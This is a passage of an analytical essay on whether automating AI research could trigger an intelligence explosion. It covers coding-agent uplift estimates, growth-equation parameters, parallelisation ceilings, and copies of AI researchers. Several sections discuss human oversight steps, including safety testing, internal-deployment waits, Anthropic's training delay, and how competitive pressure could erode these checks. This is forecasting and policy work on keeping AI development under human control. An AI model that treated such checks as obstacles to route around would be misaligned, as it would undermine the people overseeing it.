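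Some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR now generate code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws how a project's tasks depend on one another. People may also write more code than their research needs because coding with AI is fun. They are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, since developers in the 2025 trial thought it had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

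After weighing these problems, Kwa concluded that the uplift from coding agents was probably more than 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. It could also be higher, because the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22 if AI made the other half of the job just 1.3 times faster.

Others at METR disagreed. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, found a doubling plausible for a single researcher but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one measure. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of what remained might be worth very little, leaving only about 2.5 times as much useful code. In the Cobb-Douglas case, that would mean an uplift of about 1.6. The objection seems fair because neither adjustment is extreme and together they bring the estimate well below 2.

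Experiments also need computing power, so Kwa used a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to convert an uplift of 2.83 into research and development at 1.77 times the usual pace. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5.

Later estimates are much higher. METR found in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, though this finding applies to well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

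Cotra estimates how large a speed-up researchers would need to double the overall pace of AI development. Capabilities also depend on the computing power used for training, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times faster. If labour and experiments matter about equally in finding those methods, researchers would need a speed-up of about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten because the easier discoveries run out sooner, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

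Newer models and AI help with tasks other than coding may explain some of the difference from Kwa's figure. The estimates also imply different limits on how much work can stay at human pace. Under a strict version of Amdahl's law, the steps that continue at their old pace can originally have taken at most 40% of a researcher's time if the uplift is 2.5, and at most 10% if it is ten.

### Which steps stay with people?

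According to Scientific American, Anthropic has argued that the human role is shrinking at every step of building AI. People still judge results, allocate computing power, test for safety and approve launches. The reasons for keeping people in these steps differ, as do the delays each step causes.

Judging results may be hard to automate because the right answer is slow to appear. A forecasting model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separates two skills that people often lump together as research taste. The first is predicting whether an improvement found in a small experiment will hold at full scale. An AI can practise this because the full-scale run eventually shows whether the prediction was right. The second is telling whether a better score means a more useful AI model, which may take months of real use to find out.

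In the model's baseline, the first skill improves six times as fast as the second, and the forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything is February 2029. If both skills improve at the faster rate, the date moves to June 2027, so slow improvement in one kind of judgement adds 20 months to the forecast. The slow rate is an assumption, though, and the model includes no independent evidence that this skill will lag so far behind.

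An AI system could draw up a plan for spending on computing power in minutes, but the company's leaders answer for the money. They can keep control of spending without approving each experiment, for example by setting a budget every quarter and letting AI agents spend within it. The human decision might then take as long as it does now but hold up the work only four times a year.

Approving a public launch delays self-improvement even less, because a company can use a new model for its own research before selling it. Self-improvement depends directly on a different approval, the one that lets researchers use the model inside the company.

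Safety testing could delay that internal use for longer, since some faults appear only over days or weeks. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal minimum testing period. A company would file a digital fingerprint of each version of a new model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at ten days but might have to rise to 90, because problems with large groups of agents or very long tasks are harder to find in a short test. Testing would then take longer even as the work around it sped up.

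People can also keep checking AI systems without slowing their development. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering the models it had in mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review appeared in November, nearly four months after the report's mid-July cutoff. That was too late to delay those models, though the review may influence how Anthropic handles later ones.

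### Competition against accountability

A company that waits for people risks losing to one that doesn't. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped a promise to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic warned in the new policy that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

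*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, judged it better for Anthropic to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. It also warned that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. If they did, competition could remove human checks across the industry, even though each company would have preferred everyone to keep them.

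*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people are too quick to invoke competitive pressure. In its example, somebody tells an AI system to cure Alzheimer's disease, and the system hires other systems to build data centres, mines and power stations. Nearly all the economic activity is between machines, but it still serves a human goal and is subject to human laws, property rights and judgements about acceptable risk. The essay calls the slow adaptation of institutions "often a feature, not a bug".

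Like the essay's history of Indian drug makers, this example is less relevant to research inside an AI company, where the same managers can decide how much to check and how long to wait. They still have a reason to keep some checks, because mistakes can hurt even a company that cares only about winning.

Suppose a review delays a training run by three days, at a cost of £10 million a day, and has a 5% chance of catching a fault that would cost the company £1 billion. The review saves £50 million on average and costs £30 million, so it is worth doing. If faster progress raises the cost of delay to £20 million a day, the review costs £60 million, and the company will want to drop it unless the possible damage has also grown. More powerful models could well raise both the cost of delay and the possible damage.

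Accountability matters because the company may not bear all the damage. If half the £1 billion would fall on outsiders, the review saves the company only £25 million, and the company would drop it even at the original cost of delay. Liability or regulation can make the company take the outsiders' half into account.

On this reasoning, people will stop checking small experiments and routine code long before they stop approving the largest training runs. Even a few remaining checks could take up much of the time that is left, because under Amdahl's law the length of a step matters more than the number of steps.

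Competition can favour caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, and he accepts that commercial pressure towards lower standards is "very real".

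### Anthropic's chosen delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

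Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones.

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose a good part of a lead in that time. But the delay seems to have far less effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group thinks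 this estimate is slightly too low.

A six-week delay to pretraining can set progress back by only a few days, because researchers keep finding better methods with the models they already have, and the training run can use those methods when it starts in January. annawang gives a similar reason for letting further training continue during the proposed safety wait, since improvements in methods would accumulate while training was paused. The estimate of a few days covers only the delay to pretraining, so any effect of moving 100 people to other work would be additional.

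The 14-day wait acts on the loop more directly, and would apply again to every new model. Amodei has described such waits as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). A fixed 14-day delay in each generation would allow at most 26 generations a year. Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, which would allow about four to six.

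Lifland projects that if companies kept to the 14-day wait throughout takeoff, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. The effect may be larger on later milestones because the wait takes up a larger share of each generation as generations get shorter. Fourteen days is about 4% of a generation that takes a year, but half of one that takes four weeks.

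Gould and Bostock looked further ahead, to superintelligence, and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays stay fairly small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so their broad agreement does little to confirm them.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. With one wait per generation, the waits would add only 84 days in total, even if all research stopped during each one.

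Restricting how much research a company can do appears to have a larger effect than making it wait for its newest model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Companies would be unlikely to accept such a large restriction unilaterally. Even the 14-day wait would become harder to keep as model generations got shorter, because a rival that skipped it would gain more each time. Amodei's proposed law would deal with this by binding every frontier developer, and would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially.

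## How much does research speed up when researchers are multiplied?

Amdahl's law limits a company for as long as some of its work continues at the old pace. If AI systems learn to do every research task, the number of researchers could rise enormously, and the pace of progress would depend on how much the extra ones contribute. Economists who study long-run growth have an equation for this:

growth rate of A = L^λ · A^(−β)

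Here A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The full version includes a constant, which only sets the units. In AI research, A can stand for software quality, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to get the same result.

The parallelisation exponent, λ, measures how much extra researchers speed up progress when they work at the same time. Researchers repeat one another's experiments, wait for one another and spend time comparing notes, and λ combines these losses in one number. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, so progress is twice as fast if λ is 1, which means nothing is lost, and 1.41 times as fast if λ is 0.5. With a thousand times as many researchers, progress is about 178 times as fast if λ is 0.75, about 32 times if it is 0.5, and less than six times if it is 0.25.

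The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A divides the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by 1.41. In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, growth was proportional to the amount of research. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a problem that Charles Jones pointed out in 1995, which is that economic growth had not sped up over the previous century even though both the population and the share of people doing research had risen greatly. A positive β is one way to explain this, because the additional researchers may only have made up for the increasing difficulty of the work.

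### When AI systems are the researchers

People take decades to raise and educate, and better technology does little to increase their number. Automated researchers run on chips. If a new method halves the computing power that each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A in the equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because each improvement then adds more research effort than the next one requires. Economists often write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. If r is exactly 1, technology grows at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

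Suppose β is 0.5. If λ is 0.75, then r is 1.5 and the growth rate rises as A^0.25. Each doubling of A takes 84% as long as the one before, and after a thousandfold improvement in the software, the growth rate is more than five times what it was at the start. If λ is only 0.4, then r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls as A^(−0.1). Each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before, and after a thousandfold improvement, the growth rate is half what it was at the start.

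Eth and Davidson illustrate the same condition with AIs that write research papers. One AI writes a paper a month, and the first doubling of the software's efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the company can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings keep getting shorter and the model reaches infinite progress after eight months. But if each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half.

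The AIs in this example lose nothing by working in parallel, so λ is 1. Real AIs might write less than twice as many papers when their number doubles. In the explosive case, each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so progress accelerates only if twice as many AIs write more than 1.5 times as many papers. If duplication and coordination reduce that multiple below 1.5, which corresponds to λ below about 0.585, progress slows down.

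An r below 1 rules out continual acceleration, but progress can still be very fast at first. Eth and Davidson suppose that full automation shortens the software's doubling time to a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

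The loop is complete only when AI can do every task. Until then, the remaining human work limits how far research can speed up, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a formula for that limit when computing power is unlimited. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ (below 1), then the most that L people can achieve with AI is

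L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

If 95% of tasks are automated and σ is zero, output can reach at most 20 times what the people could do alone, as under Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 400 times, and automating 99% of tasks raises it to 10,000 times. A few human tasks could therefore hold back a huge AI workforce severely or hardly at all, depending on how well other work can substitute for them.

### Estimating r from the past

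Nobody has observed a fully automated field, so estimates of r come from fields in which people did the research. If technology and the research workforce both grow steadily, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of the workforce. If software doubles seven times while the workforce doubles five times, r is 1.4.

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training image-recognition software doubled about every nine months. Epoch compared this with the number of people publishing in the field and arrived at an r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Its central estimates for other kinds of software vary widely:

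| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to today's AI. They then raise the estimate because it omits improvements made after the main training run, and gains from new capabilities rather than from doing the same tasks with less computing power. Each of these might double r, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. Finally, they reduce it to between about 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, whereas a software intelligence explosion would be limited to a fixed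 stock of chips.

The final range for r includes values above and below 1, and its position in that range depends on adjustments that nobody has measured well. The reduction for computing power is easy to justify if labour and experiments contribute equally to research. Doubling both would double the research effort, but doubling only the researchers would raise it by a factor of 1.41. This halves λ and therefore r. However, better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and developers can learn a lot from small trials. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

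In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite newer estimates for three fields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the fields, the 90% range extends below 1. They also warn that the available data would rule out a software explosion if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that we don't know whether they have to.

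Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. If software now doubles every 4.5 months, each doubling after full automation would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It would mean that a field with twice as many researchers moves 2.6 times as fast, although duplication and coordination should keep the speedup below twofold. Some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from growing computing power, a bias that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Data from steady growth also give a much better estimate of the ratio of λ to β than of either exponent alone.

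The speed of an explosion depends on the separate values of λ and β. If both were half as large, r would be the same and progress would still accelerate. But each doubling would take 87% as long as the last instead of 76%, and a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months instead of 17. Greater losses from parallel work could therefore slow an explosion considerably even if the historical estimate of r were right.

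The data have other weaknesses. Counting authors leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful, while too broad a count includes people who contributed nothing. Most estimates also measure how much compute developers need to train a model, but the number of automated researchers depends on how much compute each one needs to run. Eth and Davidson expect the two requirements to fall at similar rates, as happened in an earlier study of image recognition.

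### Human friction is already in the figures

These estimates already reflect the effects of meetings, duplicated experiments and disputes over resources, because they are based on the progress people made in image recognition despite all these problems. Someone who doubts an explosion might want to reduce the estimates to allow for such problems, but that would count them twice. If the people working on image recognition had coordinated perfectly, they would presumably have progressed faster and the estimate of r would be higher.

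Friction changes the conclusion only if it becomes worse, or better, in populations of AI researchers far larger than any human field. With β unchanged, λ has to fall by a sixth before progress stops accelerating if r is 1.2, and by nearly half if r is 1.9. Evidence that large organisations are inefficient therefore isn't enough to rule out an explosion. A sceptic needs a reason to think that each further doubling will bring larger losses than past doublings did.

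The size of the coming increase may provide one. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. If expert-level AI systems cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could therefore have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Frontier companies now employ thousands, and Eth and Davidson estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do any kind of AI software research.

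In the economists' equation, λ is the same at every size, so growing from 10 million researchers to 20 million brings the same proportional gain as growing from 1,000 to 2,000. But λ can fall as a single organisation grows. In the earlier example based on Becker and Murphy's model, it reached zero at 225 people, when the team's total output stopped rising. A company could avoid that by dividing its AI researchers into independent teams, but those teams would be more likely to repeat one another's work.

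Economists have tested equations of this kind mostly against growth of a few per cent a year, so history offers little guidance about much faster growth. Suppose a company goes from 2,000 researchers to the equivalent of 20 million, and λ is 0.5. With ten thousand times as many researchers, research would go a hundred times as fast. Software that used to double every six months would then double in less than two days, which is less time than many single experiments take.

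Eth and Davidson are much more cautious about this first jump. They guess that full automation might shorten the doubling time from about six months to one or two, a speed-up of three to six times. If the AI workforce were a thousand times the size of the human one, that would imply a λ of only about 0.16 to 0.26. They are therefore already allowing for heavy losses, whether from crowding or a shortage of computing power for experiments.

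### A ceiling on usable researchers

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the standard equation needs another term. He contrasts research with production, where a company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many goods because it can do everything twice. If two research teams do the same work, they produce two copies of one discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if they can find different useful tasks to do at the same time and then combine the results.

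Economists' models usually allow for diminishing returns to adding researchers, but still let technology advance as fast as anyone likes if there are enough of them. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers joined the factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so the factory could use more engineers. But with any given set of tools, only a finite number of engineers would be useful.

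Trammell calls the tools and methods that raise this ceiling parallelisation technology. They help researchers divide work, carry it out, coordinate it and put the results together. His example is Anthropic's development of agent teams, which lets a project make use of more computing power at once. Google's automated tests, which help 25,000 developers share one codebase, would also fit his description. If E is the research effort available and P is the most that current tools can absorb, then

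effective research effort = the smaller of E and P

Trammell thinks parallelisation technology has usually improved quickly enough that the shortage of researchers has limited research more than the ceiling has. He gives no measurements to support this. But if he is right, the ceiling has rarely held research back, and we can learn very little about where it lies from the historical data used to estimate r. An r above 1 would still be necessary for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but not sufficient.

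### Three ways the ceiling can move

What happens then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases, and a simplified version of his model shows the boundaries between them. Suppose that available research effort rises in proportion to A, as before, and the ceiling rises in proportion to A^φ. Once the ceiling limits research, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λφ−β), so the ceiling in effect reduces λ to λφ.

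If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, φ is 1 or more and the conventional result holds. If it improves more slowly than that, but fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of ideas, φ lies between 1/r and 1, and an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, φ equals 1/r. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

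In the table, λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, as before, and the first doubling takes six months in every row. The ceiling is assumed to limit research from the beginning, except in the top row, where it never falls behind. The last row shows a ceiling that rises even more slowly, a case Trammell does not list.

| φ | Length of each doubling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 84% of the one before | Explosion after about 3 years |
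| 0.8 | 93% of the one before | Explosion after about 7½ years |
| 0.67 | The same as the one before | A doubling every six months |
| 0.5 | 109% of the one before | Progress gradually slows |

The ceiling's starting height also matters. Trammell expects a large one-time rise when AI replaces people, because copies of a model should be easier to coordinate. Suppose the ceiling starts at a thousand times the number of AI researchers the company can run, and φ is only 0.5. Software could then improve a millionfold before the ceiling had any effect, so a slow-moving ceiling would not prevent a fast takeoff. But the ceiling could also start below the AI workforce, and a company with the equivalent of 20 million researchers might start out unable to use most of them.

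Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause an explosion despite coordination costs, but he considers the usual evidence especially inadequate for predicting when.

### Experiments that have to wait

Part of the ceiling comes from coordinating so many researchers, and part from what Trammell calls serial depth. Training runs and experiments include computations that cannot start until earlier ones finish. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes as long as its longest chain of steps. Only technical advances, such as faster chips, can reduce that time.

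No company could avoid the problem by trying everything at once. A model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter were a single bit. Storing them all with today's technology would take a device so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

A more modest plan is to start the next experiments before the current one finishes. If every experiment has three possible outcomes, each needing a different follow-up, a company would need 121 experiments instead of five to run five rounds simultaneously. For ten rounds it would need 29,524 instead of ten. Extra computing power can therefore save a few rounds of waiting, but the number of experiments roughly triples with each added round. Better judgement would help more, since a researcher who could rule out most of the outcomes in advance would need far fewer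 experiments.

The longest wait is usually for a large training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. Developers can improve a finished model through further training or better tools, without repeating that run. Eth and Davidson say that more efficient methods can also shorten the runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could finish a run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model.

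Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, as long as each run could be somewhat shorter than the last. But runs could keep getting shorter without ever falling below some minimum length. That minimum would cap the number of generations a year, as a fixed waiting period would, so an explosion that depended on new training runs would require their length to keep falling towards zero. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much such waits would slow progress.

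### Objections to the ceiling

One reader of Trammell's argument pointed out that it applies to research, not to the whole economy. If robots could build more robots, output could still explode, because production can grow by repeating the same work. This follows from Trammell's own starting point. But such growth would require mines, factories and power stations, so it does not make a software explosion within months any more likely.

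The same reader expects that AI systems will eventually solve much of the coordination problem by learning continuously and exchanging internal states instead of written messages. A large group could then avoid overlapping plans. The reader does not expect this soon, and even if it happened, some research steps would still have to be done in sequence.

An argument based only on the number of researchers also leaves out their ability. Chan and colleagues note that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Trammell accepts that automated researchers could quickly become more intelligent and develop better research taste, which would speed up progress without adding to their number. A better researcher might also need fewer rounds of experiments to reach an answer. This seems to me the most serious gap in the argument, but nobody knows how many ordinary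 researchers a given gain in intelligence would match.

Progress in other fields could also help. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that benefit from one another's discoveries, while higher economic output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, so software research might contribute to an explosion that it could not sustain alone. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors was enough to make growth explosive. However, Trammell says that economists and AI forecasters have so far left parallelisation technology out of their models, so this result does not show that research could absorb an unlimited number of workers.

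### How to measure it

Trammell suggests an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. They would measure how much progress each group made in a fixed period and look for the size at which additional agents mostly repeated work or got in one another's way. They could then give the agents better coordination tools and see how much that size changed. The results would help to locate the ceiling and show how readily investment can raise it.

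Losses from working in parallel are hard to distinguish from the increasing difficulty of the problem. A group of 1,000 agents might slow down because its members duplicate one another's work, or because it has already found the easy improvements. One solution would be to set every group the same target and record how long each takes to reach it. If 1,000 agents reached the target 32 times as fast as one agent, λ would be about 0.5 over that range.

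The experimenters would also have to decide how to divide the chips. If every group had the same total computing power, the larger groups might stall because they couldn't run enough experiments, even if they coordinated perfectly. If each agent had a fixed allowance instead, the results would be better evidence about coordination but weaker evidence about a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Because a small model trains quickly, the experiment would probably also understate the delays in frontier research from steps that must be done in sequence.

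Past improvements to NanoGPT could provide evidence about serial depth without any new agents. Researchers could test whether each successful change works without those that came before it. If most do, many people could have discovered them at the same time. If the later changes help only in combination with the earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order, and a larger workforce would have saved much less time.

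## Which of these costs could copies of an AI avoid?

A company should be able to use far more AI researchers at once than human ones. Trammell's reason is that new instances can start with identical weights and the same context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Several writers made similar arguments before AI could do any research.

### The case for copies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two kinds of system that could far outperform people without having better ideas than a person could. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves by adding more of them or organising them better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, lists the advantages Bostrom expected digital minds to have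 because they are software. Anyone with the hardware could make as many copies as they liked, the copies would have well-aligned goals, and some kinds of digital mind could share memories. Bostrom imagined a billion copies pooling their knowledge every hour.

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used a chess match to show what people lose because they can't be copied. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team", with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. The team played much better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov still won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky pointed out that the team could not copy its best player's skill to everyone else. A player who had half analysed a position also could not pass that state of mind to a hundred others, have each explore a variation, and then combine what they found.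 He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, which substantially weakens the example.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes what an economy of copied minds might look like. Its "ems" are software emulations of particular human brains. An employer trains one em for a job and then makes as many copies as needed, or copies a whole team that already works well together. "Spurs", copies that exist for a single short task and then end or retire, do most of the work. Managers run faster than their staff, so each can supervise more of them.

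*What fully automated firms will look like*, a 2025 essay by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, applies the idea to a whole company. Patel imagines Google with a million copies of its best engineers, with the same skills and judgement. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and plan every product. A central AI could absorb whatever the copies learned. Patel expects almost no miscommunication in such a firm. He is writing about future AIs that can do basically anything a person can, and he is 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how firms made up of such AIs will work.

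### Why adding scientists helps so little

Yudkowsky thought that science gained remarkably little from extra scientists. Their number had grown vastly, yet he saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He admitted that he was judging most fields from a distance.

How much copies would help depends on why adding scientists has not sped up progress much. Problems may have become harder about as fast as the number of scientists grew. Or discoveries may have to build on one another, so that extra people have little to do until the next one arrives. In either case, AI researchers would face the same limits. But Yudkowsky thought human institutions were a more plausible cause, for example because scientists cling to old theories until they retire, or because funders can't tell which scientists are good. AIs would not necessarily have those problems.

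Readers of *Superintelligence 5* argued over the same question. One had counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. This reader blamed organisation, because scientists cannot absorb or even notice most of what their colleagues produce. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were simple enough for many laboratories to do, but within a few years a publishable result could require stacking several flawless layers, wiring them up and destroying the base they sat on. The organisational explanation also seems to imply that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its eighteenth-century size, which the physicist doubted.

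The physicist's reply convincingly rebuts the claim that extra scientists add nothing, but it is consistent with large organisational losses. Copying an AI could reverse some of these losses, which lower λ in the growth equation, but it would not change the effect of harder problems, which raise β.

### What copying does to each cause

Of the five causes of coordination cost in human organisations, copying comes closest to removing slow training. In Brooks's example, a team of three had nine person-months of work left and two months to do it, and lost time explaining the project to two newcomers. An AI company could instead copy an instance already working on the project, along with everything in its context. Five workers have ten person-months in two months, so they would meet the deadline if redividing the work and the extra testing took less than one person-month. Hanson adds that employers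 would want trainees to vary a lot, since they could copy the best and ignore the rest.

Copies would still incur training costs for anything learned on the job. Hanson's spurs, which are short-lived copies, cost a half to a third as much as longer-lived workers, but they lose the chance to learn from their tasks. Similarly, when one of today's AI instances finishes, its experience is lost unless it leaves notes for others to read or the developer trains a later model on its records.

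Copying reduces slow communication but does not remove it. In the earlier example, a company of 10,000 has seven people reporting to each manager, so a message between two engineers could pass through ten links and keep about 35% of its detail. If managers ran 14 times as fast as their staff, each might supervise about 100. The company would then need three levels instead of six, and a message would pass through at most four links and keep about 66% of its detail. Full logs also help, because a manager who doubts a summary can read the original.

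Patel goes further and expects AIs to exchange the numbers they compute internally, without turning them into words. But he suggests in a footnote that discrete tokens, not necessarily in a human language, may work better, because having to compress a thought into a short message can turn a mass of information into an insight. The receiver also has to process each message, however fast it arrives.

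When knowledge is scattered, copying an AI removes most of the search for expertise, but each copy still has to find out what the others learned that day. In Garicano's hierarchies, workers pass difficult questions up to experts, whereas copies of one model all start with the expert's training. The questions they cannot answer will mostly be new ones, and passing those to another copy helps only if it has more time to think or has seen something relevant. Patel expects companies to spend heavily on this extra thinking at the top. He suggests Google could justify spending $100 billion a year to run its central AI, since one good strategic decision could be worth billions.

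Applying one leader's judgement everywhere would also prevent the poor decisions that distant managers make when they misunderstand a plan, but a mistake in that judgement would spread just as widely. Patel accepts that any company's internal planning needs an outside test, which for a business is profit and loss. In AI research the equivalent is an experiment or a full training run, and the company has to wait for the result.

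Many conflicting incentives come from careers and pay, which copies do not have. An AI engineer gains nothing by shirking, hoarding knowledge to become irreplaceable, or enlarging a department to impress a superior. Trammell adds that AI researchers will presumably not be tempted to leave and found a competitor, and that some economic models suggest this would greatly speed up technological development. Employers may hide parts of a project from human staff who could take the secrets elsewhere, but with copies that reason for secrecy would mostly disappear. The risk of hacking would still be a reason to limit what each instance can see. People will also bring their own incentives into the company as long as they set its budgets.

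Copies could not avoid the dependencies within the task. A thousand copies cannot test a model before one of them has trained it, and two changes that interfere with each other will do so no matter who wrote them. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, made a related point in response to his suggestion that ems would have little interest in programming tools designed "for dummies". The reader argued that programmers divide large systems into simpler parts because the problem is difficult for everyone, and that brilliant ems would use their extra ability to build more complicated systems. Copies might guess one another's conventions more often than strangers would, which would prevent some mismatches, but they would still have to put the parts together and test the result.

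AI development may have fewer of these dependencies than other software. *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke* (Casado and Nagaraj, 2026) argues that Brooks's law does not apply to AI development, because small teams can improve a model by giving it more data and computing power. It reports that the larger AI companies earn nearly three times as much revenue per employee as other technology companies. That figure is weak evidence about coordination, because it also reflects how much customers want the product. Casado is also a partner in a venture capital firm. Lambert's account of post-training, in which many separate improvements must work together, is evidence against this argument. If Casado and Nagaraj are right, large teams are no longer the main constraint, so replacing them with well-coordinated copies would help less.

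### Thinking faster instead of adding workers

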